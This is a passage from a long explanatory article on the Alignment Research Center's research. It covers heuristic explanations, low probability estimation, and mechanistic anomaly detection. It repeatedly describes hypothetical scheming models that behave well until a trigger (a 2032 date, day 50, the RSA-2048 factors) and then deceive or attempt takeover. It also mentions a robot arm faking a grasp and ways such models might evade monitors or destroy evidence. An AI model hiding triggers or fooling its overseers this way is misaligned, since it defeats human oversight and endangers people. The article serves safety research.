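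This could also connect the search for advice with watching training. Training produces the network from a short description, so a record of training might help E find the faster programs. Winer says that ARC does not fully understand this connection and describes this part of the agenda as full of half-baked thoughts. He attributes this to ARC not having even one non-trivial case that it fully understands. He writes that good examples in simple models of computation would be a huge win and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

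## Can explanations handle facts learned from real data?

The networks in ARC's experiments either had random weights or had learned tasks that a few lines of mathematics define completely. A chatbot, however, learns mostly from text that people wrote. While Matolcsi worked at ARC, he noticed that his colleagues often put off the hardest questions until they had a way to deal with real data. He came to think that the project would most likely fail at dealing with such data.

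His example is GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that continues "Barack" with "Obama". The reason lies in American political history, so someone who studied only the weights might find where GPT-2 stores the association but could not deduce why it is true. The association is an empirical regularity, a fact about the outside world that a model learned from data and that its own computation cannot explain. An explanation of GPT-2 has to include it as a brute fact.

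But if an explanation can contain brute facts, someone has to decide which ones to allow. Suppose a model behaves well in every test where the prompt asks it to behave well. If an explanation could include this as a regularity in the data, the estimator would predict good behaviour both from an honest model and from one that only pretends to be honest, and ARC would learn nothing beyond the test results.

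### How an explainer would divide its effort

In 2025, ARC planned for an algorithm to build the explanation piece by piece during training, with a compute budget equal to some percentage of the training computation. A loss function would score the explanation, so the algorithm would start with the pieces that mattered most and were easiest to explain. ARC did not plan to draw a sharp line between facts that need explaining and facts that don't, but it hoped that by the time the budget ran out, the explanation would cover every part of the model's behaviour that could hide deception.

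The score would have to give no credit for explaining why "Obama" follows "Barack". It would have to give a lot of credit for breaking down "behaves well in tests" into "wants power" and "expects that pretending to be nice will help it get power", if that was how the model worked. Matolcsi knew of no good way to construct such a score and doubted that it was possible.

He gives the example of a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, and uses both facts, but has no theory that connects them. By most standards, an explanation that derived both facts from gravity would be better than one that listed them separately. But if the score rewarded this, the algorithm might use up its compute budget rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never learned. That could take far more computation than training did, and the algorithm might never get to the facts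 about deception.

ARC could not solve this by leaving all of the model's beliefs about the world unexplained, since they are probably hard to separate from the rest of its reasoning. Some of them also matter for safety. If a model would start a coup on seeing a certain signal, an estimate of the risk may depend on how often the model expects that signal to appear. A model's habits may also have causes it does not know, as people's often do. Matolcsi thought ARC would probably have to explain only what the model understands, but he was not sure this made sense. It is hard to say what a network that finds the second-largest number in a list "understands".

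A commenter gave Matolcsi a reason for optimism. Gradient descent already solves a similar problem, because it makes a network memorise "Barack Obama" but learn something general about falling objects, without anyone specifying which facts to memorise. A good way of scoring explanations might lead to the same choices, accepting a fact without further explanation only where the network had memorised it. Deception would not be one of these memorised facts, since a deceptive model deceives on purpose.

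Matolcsi replied that training allocates a network's capacity to whatever improves its performance. An explainer would have to work to expose a scheme, even though this would not help explain the model's performance, while ignoring countless other details that are equally irrelevant. He did not see what kind of score could lead an explainer to do both.

He also thought the explainer would have to start very early. Developers spend most of their training computation on pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. The explainer would have to account for the model's success at this in general enough terms that developers could later adapt the explanation to any behaviour that further training brought out. If a developer was still building on a model it had pre-trained years before, ARC might have to ask the developer to start from scratch.

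### Explanations that rely on goals

A model's success can also depend on things outside it, such as a Python interpreter, the internet or the people it talks to. An explanation taken from the weights can't contain everything about these, so ARC concluded that the explanation needed to contain only as much about them as the model has learned. Matolcsi never understood how this fitted with ARC's aim of explaining why a model actually succeeds, not just why it predicts that it will.

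Other people and AI systems are the hardest case. Someone who expects to find food in a shop tomorrow probably doesn't know where the shop buys it or how it gets there. They rely on the staff being fairly competent and having the job of stocking the shelves. Matolcsi calls this a teleological explanation, one based on an agent's goal and its competence at pursuing that goal. He thinks there is no other concise way to explain events in a world full of agents.

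But if ARC allowed too much of this, it could explain the diamond in the vault by saying that a competent AI system has the goal of making the cameras show a diamond. That is equally true of a system that guards the diamond and one that puts a picture in front of the camera. Even if ARC ruled out this explanation for the system itself, the problem would return if the system hired people or designed another AI to do the work. Matolcsi did not know how much ARC would allow.

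### Why ARC cannot avoid the question

In 2025 Hilton conceded that no realistic use in alignment could avoid these questions, with the possible exception of a formally defined catastrophe on formally defined inputs. Even then, he noted, the model would have learned from real data, so ARC would have to limit its explanation to what was relevant to the catastrophe, rather than everything relevant to the model's loss. He was also unsure whether even a formally defined event could be explained without empirical regularities, and he thought the restriction to formal definitions would make the result less useful.

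A generative network could provide a formal definition of realistic inputs. It would turn random numbers from a bell curve into requests like those that users send, so how often the model causes a catastrophe on these requests would be a purely mathematical question. But the generator would have to learn from real requests, so ARC would then have to explain the behaviour of a second network full of patterns learned from data.

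### What Christiano says has changed

In his 2026 reply to Matolcsi, Christiano wrote that ARC had expected to treat even some logical facts as brute, such as a chess queen being worth nine pawns. He agreed that this was alarming, because if someone accepts the queen's value without an explanation, it is unclear why they shouldn't accept "the model tells the truth" the same way.

ARC now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system. It accepts unexplained facts only about inputs from an unknown source. For example, if a chess model is 96.2 percent less likely to beat a particular opponent after losing its queen, ARC should be able to derive that figure mechanistically, and more accurately than by playing out many games. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says a chess model avoids some of the problems of unknown inputs, but he expects it to be just as hard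 to explain mechanistically as a language model.

Under the new rule, an explanation of the GPT-2 example can take as given that "Obama" usually follows "Barack" in text that people write, because this is a fact about the data. But the estimator has to derive from the weights that GPT-2 outputs "Obama" after "Barack", because that is a fact about a computation. Similarly, an explanation can take as given how often users ask for a certain kind of help, but not that the model responds honestly when they do. This closes the loophole Matolcsi described, at least in principle. The rule also makes failure easier to recognise, because ARC can't blame the data if it fails to explain a chess model.

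Christiano also thinks ARC no longer has to divide an explainer's effort among a model's behaviours. ARC used to imagine an estimator G(X | π) with an explanation π chosen for the question X. It now imagines a family of estimators G_m(X | π), where m is the amount of computation each can use. A network with a trillion parameters would have a single explanation of about the same size, which would describe the structure the network had learned and help with typical questions. A very specific question might need extra advice, perhaps n bits if it takes n bits to pick out the question. A question chosen from a million possibilities might need about 20 bits.

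The estimator would handle the unstructured details itself, and would capture more of them as m increased. In the earlier example of a circuit that depends on only 10 of its 100 input bits, the explanation identifies those 10 bits, and the estimator finds the average by running all 1,024 cases. Nobody has to decide beforehand which cases to explain.

An older post by the Alignment Research Center uses the Game of Life to show why some of the work should be left to the estimator. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that turn on and off according to rules that can be stated in perhaps 200 bits. Explaining a regularity in the grid might require specifying a particular pattern of 250 cells, so an explanation can be longer than the rules of the system it explains. But if the pattern matters only because it often arises by chance, a search that takes no more computation than running the grid should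 also find it.

If this works, it addresses the worry that an explainer will waste its budget on the wrong parts of the network. But it requires ARC to capture all the learned structure in an explanation roughly as large as the network, and ARC can't yet do this for a network with 432 parameters.

### Which facts about the world to learn

Christiano acknowledges that ARC still has to choose which facts about the data to model. ARC plans to learn these facts much as an ordinary network would, by gradient descent on a prediction loss, but it would predict various intermediate quantities instead of the data itself. The aim is to learn roughly the same facts as the model did. The model learned by reducing its own loss, so Christiano argues that if ARC learns everything about the environment needed to predict that loss, it should learn at least everything the model could have learned.

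This is a reasonable answer to the example of the apples and the Moon. If the two separate facts are enough to predict the model's loss, ARC doesn't need to derive them from gravity.

Christiano relies on simplicity to exclude "the model always behaves well when asked" from the accepted facts. "Obama" following "Barack" is a simple regularity that takes up a tiny share of a model's parameters. The claim that a particular model M always behaves well is about as complicated as M, because it has to specify M. It could be a fact about the data if someone had removed every example on which M misbehaved, but no sensible learning method would adopt such a complicated hypothesis.

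Some data has no description simpler than the data itself. If someone chose a function's values at random, for instance, an explanation could only list them. But Christiano says a model has to do interesting internal work to be misaligned, and that this work involves algorithms for things like planning, memory and inference. He expects ARC to be able to derive such a model's behaviour from its algorithms and a smaller set of facts about the data.

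The argument gives a good reason not to accept a model's good behaviour without an explanation, but it doesn't guarantee that ARC will learn every fact it needs. Suppose a pretender would stop behaving well once it read about an event that happened after its training. ARC might understand exactly how the model would react, but its description of future inputs might assign the event almost no probability. The estimated risk would then be far too low, even though the analysis of the network was correct. Christiano accepts that what ARC learns about the data has to generalise well.

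He feels "pretty good" about the approach and says ARC could test it quickly after learning to explain networks in purely computational settings. He also denies that ARC keeps moving the hard part of the problem out of sight. If ARC explained strong chess models but then made no progress on language models, that would suggest that much of the difficulty had been in the data after all.

### Estimating an average over unknown inputs

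In his overview for the Alignment Research Center, Winer gives a simple example of how ARC could combine learned facts about the inputs with a mechanistic estimate. Nobody can work out from first principles how often people ask a chatbot for homework help or relationship advice, so someone has to count. He thinks it is safe to learn such facts from data because nothing has optimised the parameters of nature to look good to people, whereas gradient descent has heavily optimised the model to do so, and quite possibly to fool them.

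Suppose each input x is a single number from a Gaussian distribution with a known variance but an unknown mean. The goal is to estimate the average of f(x) from T samples of x. Winer's method has two steps:

1. Use the samples to estimate the mean of the inputs.
2. Calculate the average of f mechanistically for a Gaussian with that mean.

For example, suppose the variance is 1, the true mean is 0, and f is a ReLU. The estimated mean has an expected squared error of 1/T. A small increase in the mean raises the ReLU's average output by half as much, because the ReLU outputs zero for the negative half of the inputs. The final estimate therefore has a squared error of about (1/2)² × 1/T, or 0.25/T. Running the ReLU on the T samples and averaging the results gives a squared error of 0.341/T. Both errors shrink in proportion to 1/T, but ordinary sampling needs about 136 samples to do as well as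 Winer's method with 100.

The advantage of Winer's method over sampling depends on f. When T is large, the method's squared error divided by sampling's squared error equals the square of the correlation between x and f(x). If f is a straight line, the correlation is perfect and the method has no advantage. If f is 1 when x is above 3 and 0 otherwise, the correlation is weak and the advantage is large. The table compares the two methods with 100 samples.

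| f(x) | True average | Typical error of sampling | Typical error of Winer's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| ReLU | 0.399 | 0.058 | 0.050 |
| 1 if x is above 3, otherwise 0 | 0.00135 | 0.0037 | 0.0005 |

In the last case, 87 percent of sets of 100 samples contain no number above 3, so sampling usually gives an estimate of zero. Winer's method can do better because it uses the shape of the bell curve to work out how often such numbers should appear.

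That also means Winer's method can be inaccurate when it assumes the wrong shape. Suppose one input in 200 is exactly 4 and the rest come from the same bell curve as before. About 0.63 percent of inputs are now above 3, but the 4s barely change the mean, so the method gives about 0.14 percent however many samples it uses. Sampling gets closer to the correct figure as the number of samples grows.

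A more flexible description of the inputs could fix this. Winer suggests, for example, passing a Gaussian through a diffusion network, the kind that generates images, with random parameters. He says it seems that ARC can often beat sampling once it has such a starting assumption. But nobody knows which assumption would be good enough for real users' requests. The second step also requires a good mechanistic estimate for f, and in any realistic use f would be a large trained model. In ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the estimates that clearly beat sampling are for wide networks with random weights.

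Winer's reason for trusting samples of the data is also weaker when the data comes from other agents. Some users deliberately look for requests that make a model misbehave. If a model designs another AI system and then works with it, the second system's messages become inputs to the first model, which may have had reasons to make them misleading. Christiano agrees with Matolcsi that relying on the second system's goals would be dangerous, but he treats aligning that system as a separate problem. In his reply, he doesn't say how much of an explanation may rest on the goals of other agents.

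ARC has spent very little time on concrete problems of this kind. According to Winer, ARC had no idea where to begin until a few months before he wrote, but it now has a list of well-defined technical questions that it hasn't had time to work on. These questions currently require too much background to hand to outside academics, unlike the work on estimators for new types of network.

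## Could explanations estimate the chance of a rare catastrophe?

Low probability estimation (LPE) means estimating how often a model produces an output too rare to appear in any sample of practical size. A developer who runs a model on 10,000 inputs and sees no catastrophe can't tell whether the true chance is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a trillion. At a billion requests a day, the first rate would mean about 10,000 catastrophes a day and the second about one every three years.

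The problem has three ingredients: a model M, a distribution D that determines how likely each input x is, and a catastrophe detector C, which reads the model's output and returns 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if not. The goal is to estimate

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D.

The detector can be an AI system. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the example of "M writes buggy code". To make this precise, someone could show M's output to GPT-4, ask whether the code contains bugs, and check whether the answer ends in "yes". The Alignment Research Center (ARC) imagines a detector built from many copies of a capable model that carefully investigate whether M is doing anything suspicious. A model smarter than the detector might fool it, but ARC treats that as a separate problem.

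### Training against distributions

Developers already use adversarial training, in which they search for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train the model on them. This doesn't help if they can't find the inputs. In the recorded talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) describes a model that behaves well until it believes the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates on some newspaper articles, but a capable model might notice that other details looked wrong and conclude that it was being tested.

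ARC would search for distributions instead of single inputs. An adversary looks for a distribution D on which the estimated chance of catastrophe is high, and training changes the model M to lower that estimate. D has to contain an input that triggers a catastrophe, but nobody has to know which one. Hilton suggests randomising the details that testers can't fill in convincingly, such as the name of the president.

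For example, suppose a fake article convinces the model only if ten details are right, and the testers have 20 candidates for each, including the right one. If they choose at random, an article has about a 1 in 10 trillion chance of working. The testers would never see the model misbehave, but a good enough estimator could still detect the danger, and gradient descent could then reduce the estimated risk.

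The estimator would have to find the danger in the model's structure. Hilton imagines three neurons that each detect one detail, and a bad behaviour that starts when all three are active. An estimator could identify this combination without information about what would activate each neuron.

Explanations could greatly reduce the number of runs needed. In ARC's example, a catastrophe requires three independent one-in-a-million conditions. Estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about 3 million runs in total, instead of the 10^18 needed to sample the catastrophe directly. This gives only a rough answer, since each condition would appear about once. But even 100 million runs per condition, enough to estimate each probability to within about 10 percent, would be less than a billionth of the runs needed for direct sampling.

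This shortcut requires knowing how the conditions are related. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate of 10^−18.

### The first test on language models

Wu and Hilton tested several methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. As a harmless substitute for a catastrophe, they chose a target token (a word or piece of a word) and asked how often the model would rank it as the most likely next token. The models had 48,262 tokens to choose from.

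Wu and Hilton used eight input distributions, including random hexadecimal characters, pieces of Python code, English words and Spanish words. Apart from a few fixed tokens, they drew each token in an input independently. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2^32 inputs, about 4.3 billion, from each distribution. They then selected up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5.

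Each estimation method was limited to roughly 2^16 (65,536) runs. Even a token with probability 10^−5 would appear less than once on average in that many runs, so plain sampling would usually estimate its probability as zero.

Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a new distribution that makes the target more common and then corrects for the change. If the new distribution makes an input 1,000 times as likely, a success on that input counts as a thousandth of a success. One method adjusted the probability of each input token separately, according to how much it seemed to raise the target's score. The other moved from input to input by replacing one token at a time, so it could find tokens that worked only in combination. Neither method can give a positive estimate unless it finds an input that produces the target.

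Two other methods used activation extrapolation, which doesn't need such inputs. It runs the model on ordinary inputs, records the activity in its last layer, and uses that activity to estimate how often more extreme activity would occur. The simpler of the two fitted a formula based on the bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

The other, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), was inspired by heuristic explanations. It splits each recorded pattern of activity into two uncorrelated parts, assumes that the parts are independent, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real patterns into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and a sorting trick avoids checking them one by one.

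Suppose the target wins only when both parts are unusually high, and each is high on one input in 10,000. On average, about 6.6 of the runs will have a high first part and about 6.6 a high second part, but probably none will have both. QLD pairs every first part with every second part, which produces about 43 artificial successes out of 4.3 billion pairs. This gives the right answer, 10^−8, if the parts are independent.

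For a true probability p and an estimate q, Wu and Hilton used the penalty

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

A perfect estimate scores 0, one ten times too high scores 1.40, and one ten times too low scores 6.70. The penalty for an estimate of zero would be infinite, so before scoring, the researchers adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted formula that kept them above zero. The table shows the average penalties.

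| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single guess for all tokens | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell-curve baseline | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, tokens adjusted separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, moving between inputs | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The single guess represents plain sampling, which can't distinguish between tokens this rare. QLD did better than the single guess but worse on average than both kinds of importance sampling. It had the best score in only one of the 24 combinations of model and distribution. Even the winning methods were not very accurate. An estimator that was always 11 times too high would also score about 1.48.

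With many more samples, QLD improved for a while but levelled off before it matched importance sampling. Wu and Hilton therefore blame the presumption of independence. Two parts can be uncorrelated but still dependent, for example if the same unusual inputs make both of them extreme.

### Does this count against ARC?

In *Low Probability Estimation*, Matolcsi calls the experiment a negative result for ARC's methods, because the method based on ARC's ideas did worse than the baseline. He likes the paper, but his biggest worry about low probability estimation is that it may not work at all. Hilton also says that black-box methods, which don't analyse a model's internal structure, currently perform best.

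ARC replies that a search for bad inputs can fail in principle. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular output, so importance sampling would estimate that output's probability as zero. But treating the output as random gives a sensible estimate of 2^−256. A scheming model could choose a trigger that is just as hard to find.

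An estimate that did not depend on finding bad inputs could also give developers a new way to make a model safer. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate means finding bad inputs and training on them, which is ordinary adversarial training.

The SHA-256 example shows that search is not enough for a worst-case guarantee, but it doesn't show that an explanation would succeed against a real schemer. QLD is a weak test of heuristic explanations because it uses only the last layer and doesn't explain how the earlier layers produce the activity there. Hilton says the methods ARC hopes to develop would make much more use of those layers. The experiment is good evidence against QLD's independence assumption but only slight evidence against ARC's wider approach.

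### What later work found

The ranking also depends on how the methods are scored. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that nobody could use Wu and Hilton's adjustment in practice, because fitting it requires the true probabilities. They ran the same tests without it. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD tended to overestimate probabilities, especially for those tokens.

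They introduced a family of penalties that stay finite when an estimate is zero. Under a version that penalizes overestimates and underestimates about equally, QLD performed best of the older methods on the two-layer model, ahead of importance sampling.

Parulekar and Liu also developed a method that estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. A probability of 10^−9 is roughly the chance of passing 30 tests in a row when half of the candidates pass each one. The method simulates patterns of last-layer activity, keeps those closest to producing the target, makes varied copies of them, and repeats the process with a stricter test. With the balanced penalty, it beat all the older methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With a penalty that treats underestimates as much worse, which seems more appropriate for catastrophes, QLD could beat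 it because QLD's errors were usually overestimates.

The new method assumes a shape for the distribution of activity, and Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to this assumption. The reference probabilities are uncertain too. A token with probability 10^−9 would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured probability could easily be off by half through chance.

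Other researchers are working on more realistic outputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell, Singhal and colleagues, estimates how often a model would give a harmful answer if someone repeated the same request many times. The researchers alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common and then correct for this, as in importance sampling. According to Parulekar and Liu, this method needs far fewer samples than ordinary testing. It could be useful to developers much sooner than ARC's work, but it measures the risk only for requests that someone has already thought of.

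After the language-model experiments, Hilton's team turned to theory and simpler networks, which led to the matching sampling principle. The resulting cumulant-propagation algorithm has done well at LPE on random networks. Wu and colleagues tested it on networks with four hidden layers of width 256, replacing the last ReLU with a function that returns 1 when its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. They gave the algorithm about as much computation as sampling uses in 5,695 runs.

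Its typical error was less than 30 percent of the true value even for probabilities of about 1 in 570,000, which is 100 times lower than 1 in 5,695. It beat every baseline until the probabilities reached about 1 in 57 million, nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,695. This result is much better for mechanistic estimation than QLD's, but the networks had random weights, so they contained no learned behaviour that could hide a trigger.

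To be useful for safety, ARC's estimators need to do much better than sampling on trained networks, which ARC expects but has not shown. Matching sampling would not be enough, because an estimator could do that on very rare catastrophes by always answering zero. If a catastrophe has probability p, sampling with N runs has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/N. Always answering zero has a squared error of p², which is smaller when p is less than about 1/N.

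### Choosing the right inputs

An estimate of how often a model will fail depends on the inputs it actually receives. Matolcsi imagines a model that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. Suppose each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability that a prompt has all three is (2/10,000)³, or 8 in a trillion. If they always occur together, the probability is 2 in 10,000, 25 million times higher.

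The relation between these properties depends on what people write, so studying the model may not reveal it. When Matolcsi worked at ARC, the organisation held that an estimator needed to capture such correlations only as well as the model did. He found this reasonable, but it made him doubt that LPE could predict ordinary misbehaviour, since a model probably contains no information about how often something will trigger that misbehaviour.

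ARC now plans to learn facts about the inputs from data, as a separate step. That should help with common patterns, but two examples of each property in 10,000 prompts give very little evidence about how often all three occur together.

LPE could also be useful if developers treat the estimate only as a number to reduce in training. The input distribution then doesn't have to match real use. Matolcsi thinks this idea is promising, especially with much simpler tools than ARC wants to build. LPE could improve adversarial training even if the estimates were not reliable enough to show that a model was safe.

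But he thinks the distributions would be very hard to construct. Every input has to look realistic, and the adversary has to guess what kind of input might cause trouble without being able to name one that would. Hilton's idea of randomising details makes it easier to produce realistic inputs. It helps less with the guessing, because testers have to suspect that the date matters before they write articles from 2032.

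Matolcsi's hardest case is an old example of Christiano's. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes that nobody knows. A model could behave well until a prompt contains the two primes, which it could easily check by multiplying them, and then start a coup. People will one day have enough computing power to find the primes, and the model could keep behaving well until then.

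Any distribution that testers build before that day will give the right primes a minuscule probability. A random string of 1,024 bits has about a 1 in 10^308 chance of being one of them. Even a perfect estimate of the risk would therefore be extremely small, and training to reduce it would have no noticeable effect because tiny errors elsewhere would matter far more.

Hilton suggests that testers could partly get around problems like this by describing a distribution without being able to produce examples from it. His example is the set of all inputs that a scrambling function turns into a long string of zeros. Similarly, testers could ask about all prompts that contain the prime factors of RSA-2048, and an estimator that captured how the model works might give a high risk for those prompts. But the testers would have to think of RSA-2048 first, and a schemer could choose from a huge number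 of similar puzzles. Matolcsi says ARC acknowledged the problem and believed it would need more sophisticated versions of LPE, but he knew of no proposed solution.

### Knowing "as much as the model does"

Matolcsi gives an example of a question he thinks LPE would eventually have to answer. Someone picks ten random words from an English dictionary and gives them to ChatGPT as a prompt. What is the probability that it writes at least 100 words in response and ends with "I want to kill you"?

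He thinks the chance of that ending is clearly impossible to estimate reliably, because a story could reach it in so many unlikely ways. If ChatGPT could also search the web as it wrote, the chance would depend on what it found.

ARC usually replied that its estimates only had to be as good as the model's own knowledge, not precise in an absolute sense. Matolcsi's colleagues sometimes spoke of what gradient descent "knows", meaning roughly the probabilities that training had built into the weights because they helped the model perform well. After a year at ARC, Matolcsi still didn't understand how this applied to the chance of a particular strange ending in the ChatGPT question.

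The standard makes more sense for a schemer deciding whether to wait for a signal. Such a model might have its own estimate of how likely the signal is, and extracting that estimate would be very useful. But Matolcsi said this is just another case of eliciting latent knowledge, like getting a model to reveal what colour it believes a ball is. The model would use the estimate in its planning on one occasion, so he didn't see how following probabilities through a whole distribution of inputs would help find it.

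The matching sampling principle sets a clearer standard because it doesn't require anyone to decide what a model "knows" about its own behaviour. Under this standard, ARC can't excuse a bad estimate for the ten-word prompt by saying that the model didn't know the answer either. If sampling could show that the ending occurred once in 10,000 responses, ARC's estimator should be able to show that too.

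### Recognising a takeover attempt

LPE can also apply to a single situation while a model is running. For example, Christiano would test for a takeover attempt by checking for a jump in the estimated chance that an investigation would find something horribly wrong. People couldn't actually investigate everything a model does.

This would be useful against a model that misbehaves only when its prompt contains the factors of RSA-2048. Developers wouldn't have to predict the trigger, because the estimator would analyse the actual prompt. They would still have to run the estimator before the model's actions took effect, and be able to stop those actions.

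The investigation would be a much more complicated catastrophe detector than a single neural network, since it could involve many people and AI systems working for days. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* sets out the theory behind LPE. In a comment titled *Do you think that catastrophe detectors will be large neural networks?*, a reader asked whether a method for one network would extend to a "bureaucracy" of language models, and warned against judging the difficulty by the easier problem. The gap between the two problems may not be too large, because estimating what happens in a single pass through a network would already require a method that could handle the abstract concepts the network uses.

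Christiano suggests a different question for a takeover so thorough that investigators would notice nothing. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, he proposes asking what people would find if they shut down all the AI systems and held a major investigation at the most damning moment. He thinks being able to answer this would provide most of what ARC wants and would require solving the core difficulties of alignment.

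Even then, he says, the method would be "far from bulletproof". For example, a model might have destroyed the evidence before the shutdown, so investigators would never discover the truth. ARC would eventually have to define a catastrophe by what caused people's observations and not only by the observations themselves, which is the unsolved problem of the diamond in the vault.

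## Could explanations detect good results reached for the wrong reasons?

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is ARC's idea for flagging cases in which a model gets its usual good result for an unusual reason. *Heuristic Arguments* (Neyman, 2023) gives a simple example of a good result with a bad cause. OpenAI tried to train a robot arm to grasp a yellow ball, but the arm learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. A second camera would have exposed this, but ARC wants a method that still works when a more capable system has faked the view from every camera.

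### Checking for the normal reason

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), in which Christiano describes joint work with Mark Xu, applies the idea to the diamond in the vault and the model that predicts the camera footage. The method has three steps:

1. Collect trusted cases in which the footage looks good and the diamond really is safe.
2. Find an explanation π of how the model's weights produce predictions of good footage in these cases.
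3. For each new case in which the model predicts good footage, check whether π still accounts for the prediction.

For example, π might include the fact that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The footage doesn't change, but the arrangement of atoms does, so π no longer applies, even if the fake is a perfect copy. Normally the atoms stay in place because small disturbances can't move them, but the swap was an enormous disturbance that happened to leave everything looking the same.

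The check concerns how the model processes an input rather than how odd the input looks, because a model can process a strange input normally or an ordinary one abnormally. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Neyman's thesis, illustrates this with a circuit that reads three numbers a, b and c. It outputs 1 if b is at least as large as both of the others, which happens about a third of the time, or if a equals c, which is extremely rare. One such circuit tests whether the larger of a and b equals the larger of b and c. Given 7, 2 and 7, it outputs 1 even though b is not the largest, so the usual explanation fails.

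A real model would probably predict good footage for many reasons, and tampering might be one of them even in carefully chosen data. ARC therefore picks a small ε that is larger than the share of good footage in the trusted cases that tampering could explain. A set of reasons is "plausibly good" if it explains at least 1 − ε of the good footage. The method flags a new case if at least one plausibly good set fails to explain it.

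Suppose the footage looks good in 70 percent of the trusted cases because nobody tried to steal the diamond, in 29.95 percent because guards stopped a thief, and in 0.05 percent because of tampering. If ε is 0.1 percent, a plausibly good set can leave out tampering but not the guards. The method would then flag a new case of tampering and accept a new case in which guards stop a thief, without anyone specifying which of the three reasons is the bad one.

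### Detecting a sudden betrayal

ARC hopes the same method could catch a scheming model. Christiano imagines a model that predicts videos but whose real goal is to produce as many paperclips as possible. During training, it always decides to answer honestly, so its answers depend only on what it believes about the videos. After deployment, it starts giving false answers to help a robot rebellion. It uses the same parts of the network as before, but its answers now depend on its strategy. If MAD flagged the change, developers could shut the model down and retrain it on that case. Christiano acknowledges that this would not be enough if even a temporary shutdown would be catastrophic, or if nobody could judge the flagged case.

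Xu described how this might work in a 2023 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. Filan's example was a model that plans to behave well until day 50 and then take over, with training covering only the first 40 days. A full explanation of the model's good behaviour would have to include two facts: the model checks the date, and the date has always been before day 50. On day 50 the second part becomes false, so the method would raise an alarm even if nobody knew what the model was about to do.

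Xu divides the problem into two halves. In the easier one, new cases come from the same distribution as the trusted ones. If nothing bad happened in a million trusted cases, the model can't be misbehaving much more often than once in a million. Developers could flag every mechanism they had not seen before, and Xu expects false alarms to be about equally rare.

That expectation depends on the model having fairly few mechanisms. In its 2022 post, ARC considers a model with a billion equally important reasons for expecting objects to stay where they are. A million trusted cases would cover at most 0.1 percent of these reasons, so at least 99.9 percent of harmless new cases would rely on a reason that the developers had never seen. ARC thinks these false alarms can be managed, for instance by making ε smaller, which requires cleaner trusted data.

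### Safe distillation

Matolcsi says ARC often assumed an easier version of the problem, called safe distillation. Developers trust a slow model T and train a faster, smarter model U to give the same answers. U might be a schemer that will stop cooperating once deployed. The goal is to detect when U's answer differs from the one T would give, without taking longer than U does.

This settles what counts as an anomaly, because T defines the right answer. It also seems possible in principle, since U has learned to solve the same problems as T and so should contain the information needed to predict T's answer.

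Matolcsi never understood how ARC would use T to find that information. The vague plan was to match parts of U with parts of T that play the same role. He objects that U and T may have no matching parts. For example, U could be a strong chess network and T a search through every possible continuation, which would take an astronomically long time. The two would often choose the same move, but Matolcsi can't imagine which part of the search would correspond to a pattern of activity in the network. He thinks more realistic cases are similarly hopeless, such as when U answers in a single pass while T writes out a long chain of reasoning, searches the web and consults people.

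The objection is strong against explanations that rely on matching parts, but an explanation might not need to. In Christiano's chess example, a program that chose to play badly would have a lower estimated chance of winning. This requires only a mechanistic estimate of how the game will end. ARC can't yet make such an estimate for a chess network. If it could, it would have solved most of the harder problem, which supports Matolcsi's view that assuming a trusted slow model doesn't help much.

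### Harmful anomalies and harmless novelty

The harder part of Xu's problem is handling a world that changes after training. Matolcsi imagines that no trusted case involved nanobots, and that a robber then sends a swarm of them to steal the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots the robber's nanobots down, and the diamond falls back into place. The diamond is safe, but Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any definition of "safe for the usual reason" could include this case and still exclude tampering with the cameras.

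ARC had seen the problem from the start. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in any trusted case, its method might flag a clever defence against a thief as readily as tampering. Xu's more ordinary example is a model trained only on dates before 2024 that triggers an alarm when the new year begins. Replying to Christiano in 2022, a reader called Vaniver argued that in important cases, people typically want an AI to do things for unusual reasons.

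Matolcsi's colleagues agreed that something as strange as the nanobots would probably cause a false alarm. He expected alarms whenever a robber used a slightly different drill, but they thought only something more outlandish would set one off. He wasn't sure the disagreement meant anything, because nobody had an algorithm that could settle it.

Xu hopes that a model's reasoning is general enough to handle most new events in the normal way. A model that has learned to add can add larger numbers than it has ever seen, and an AI journalist can report on an unexpected coup by describing what its cameras show. If the journalist started making things up to help one side, that would be a new mechanism. Filan replied that a person learning chess has to think about new things. If that counts as the same kind of reasoning because it follows the same very general principles, then an AI waiting for a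 chance to take over and then taking it might count too.

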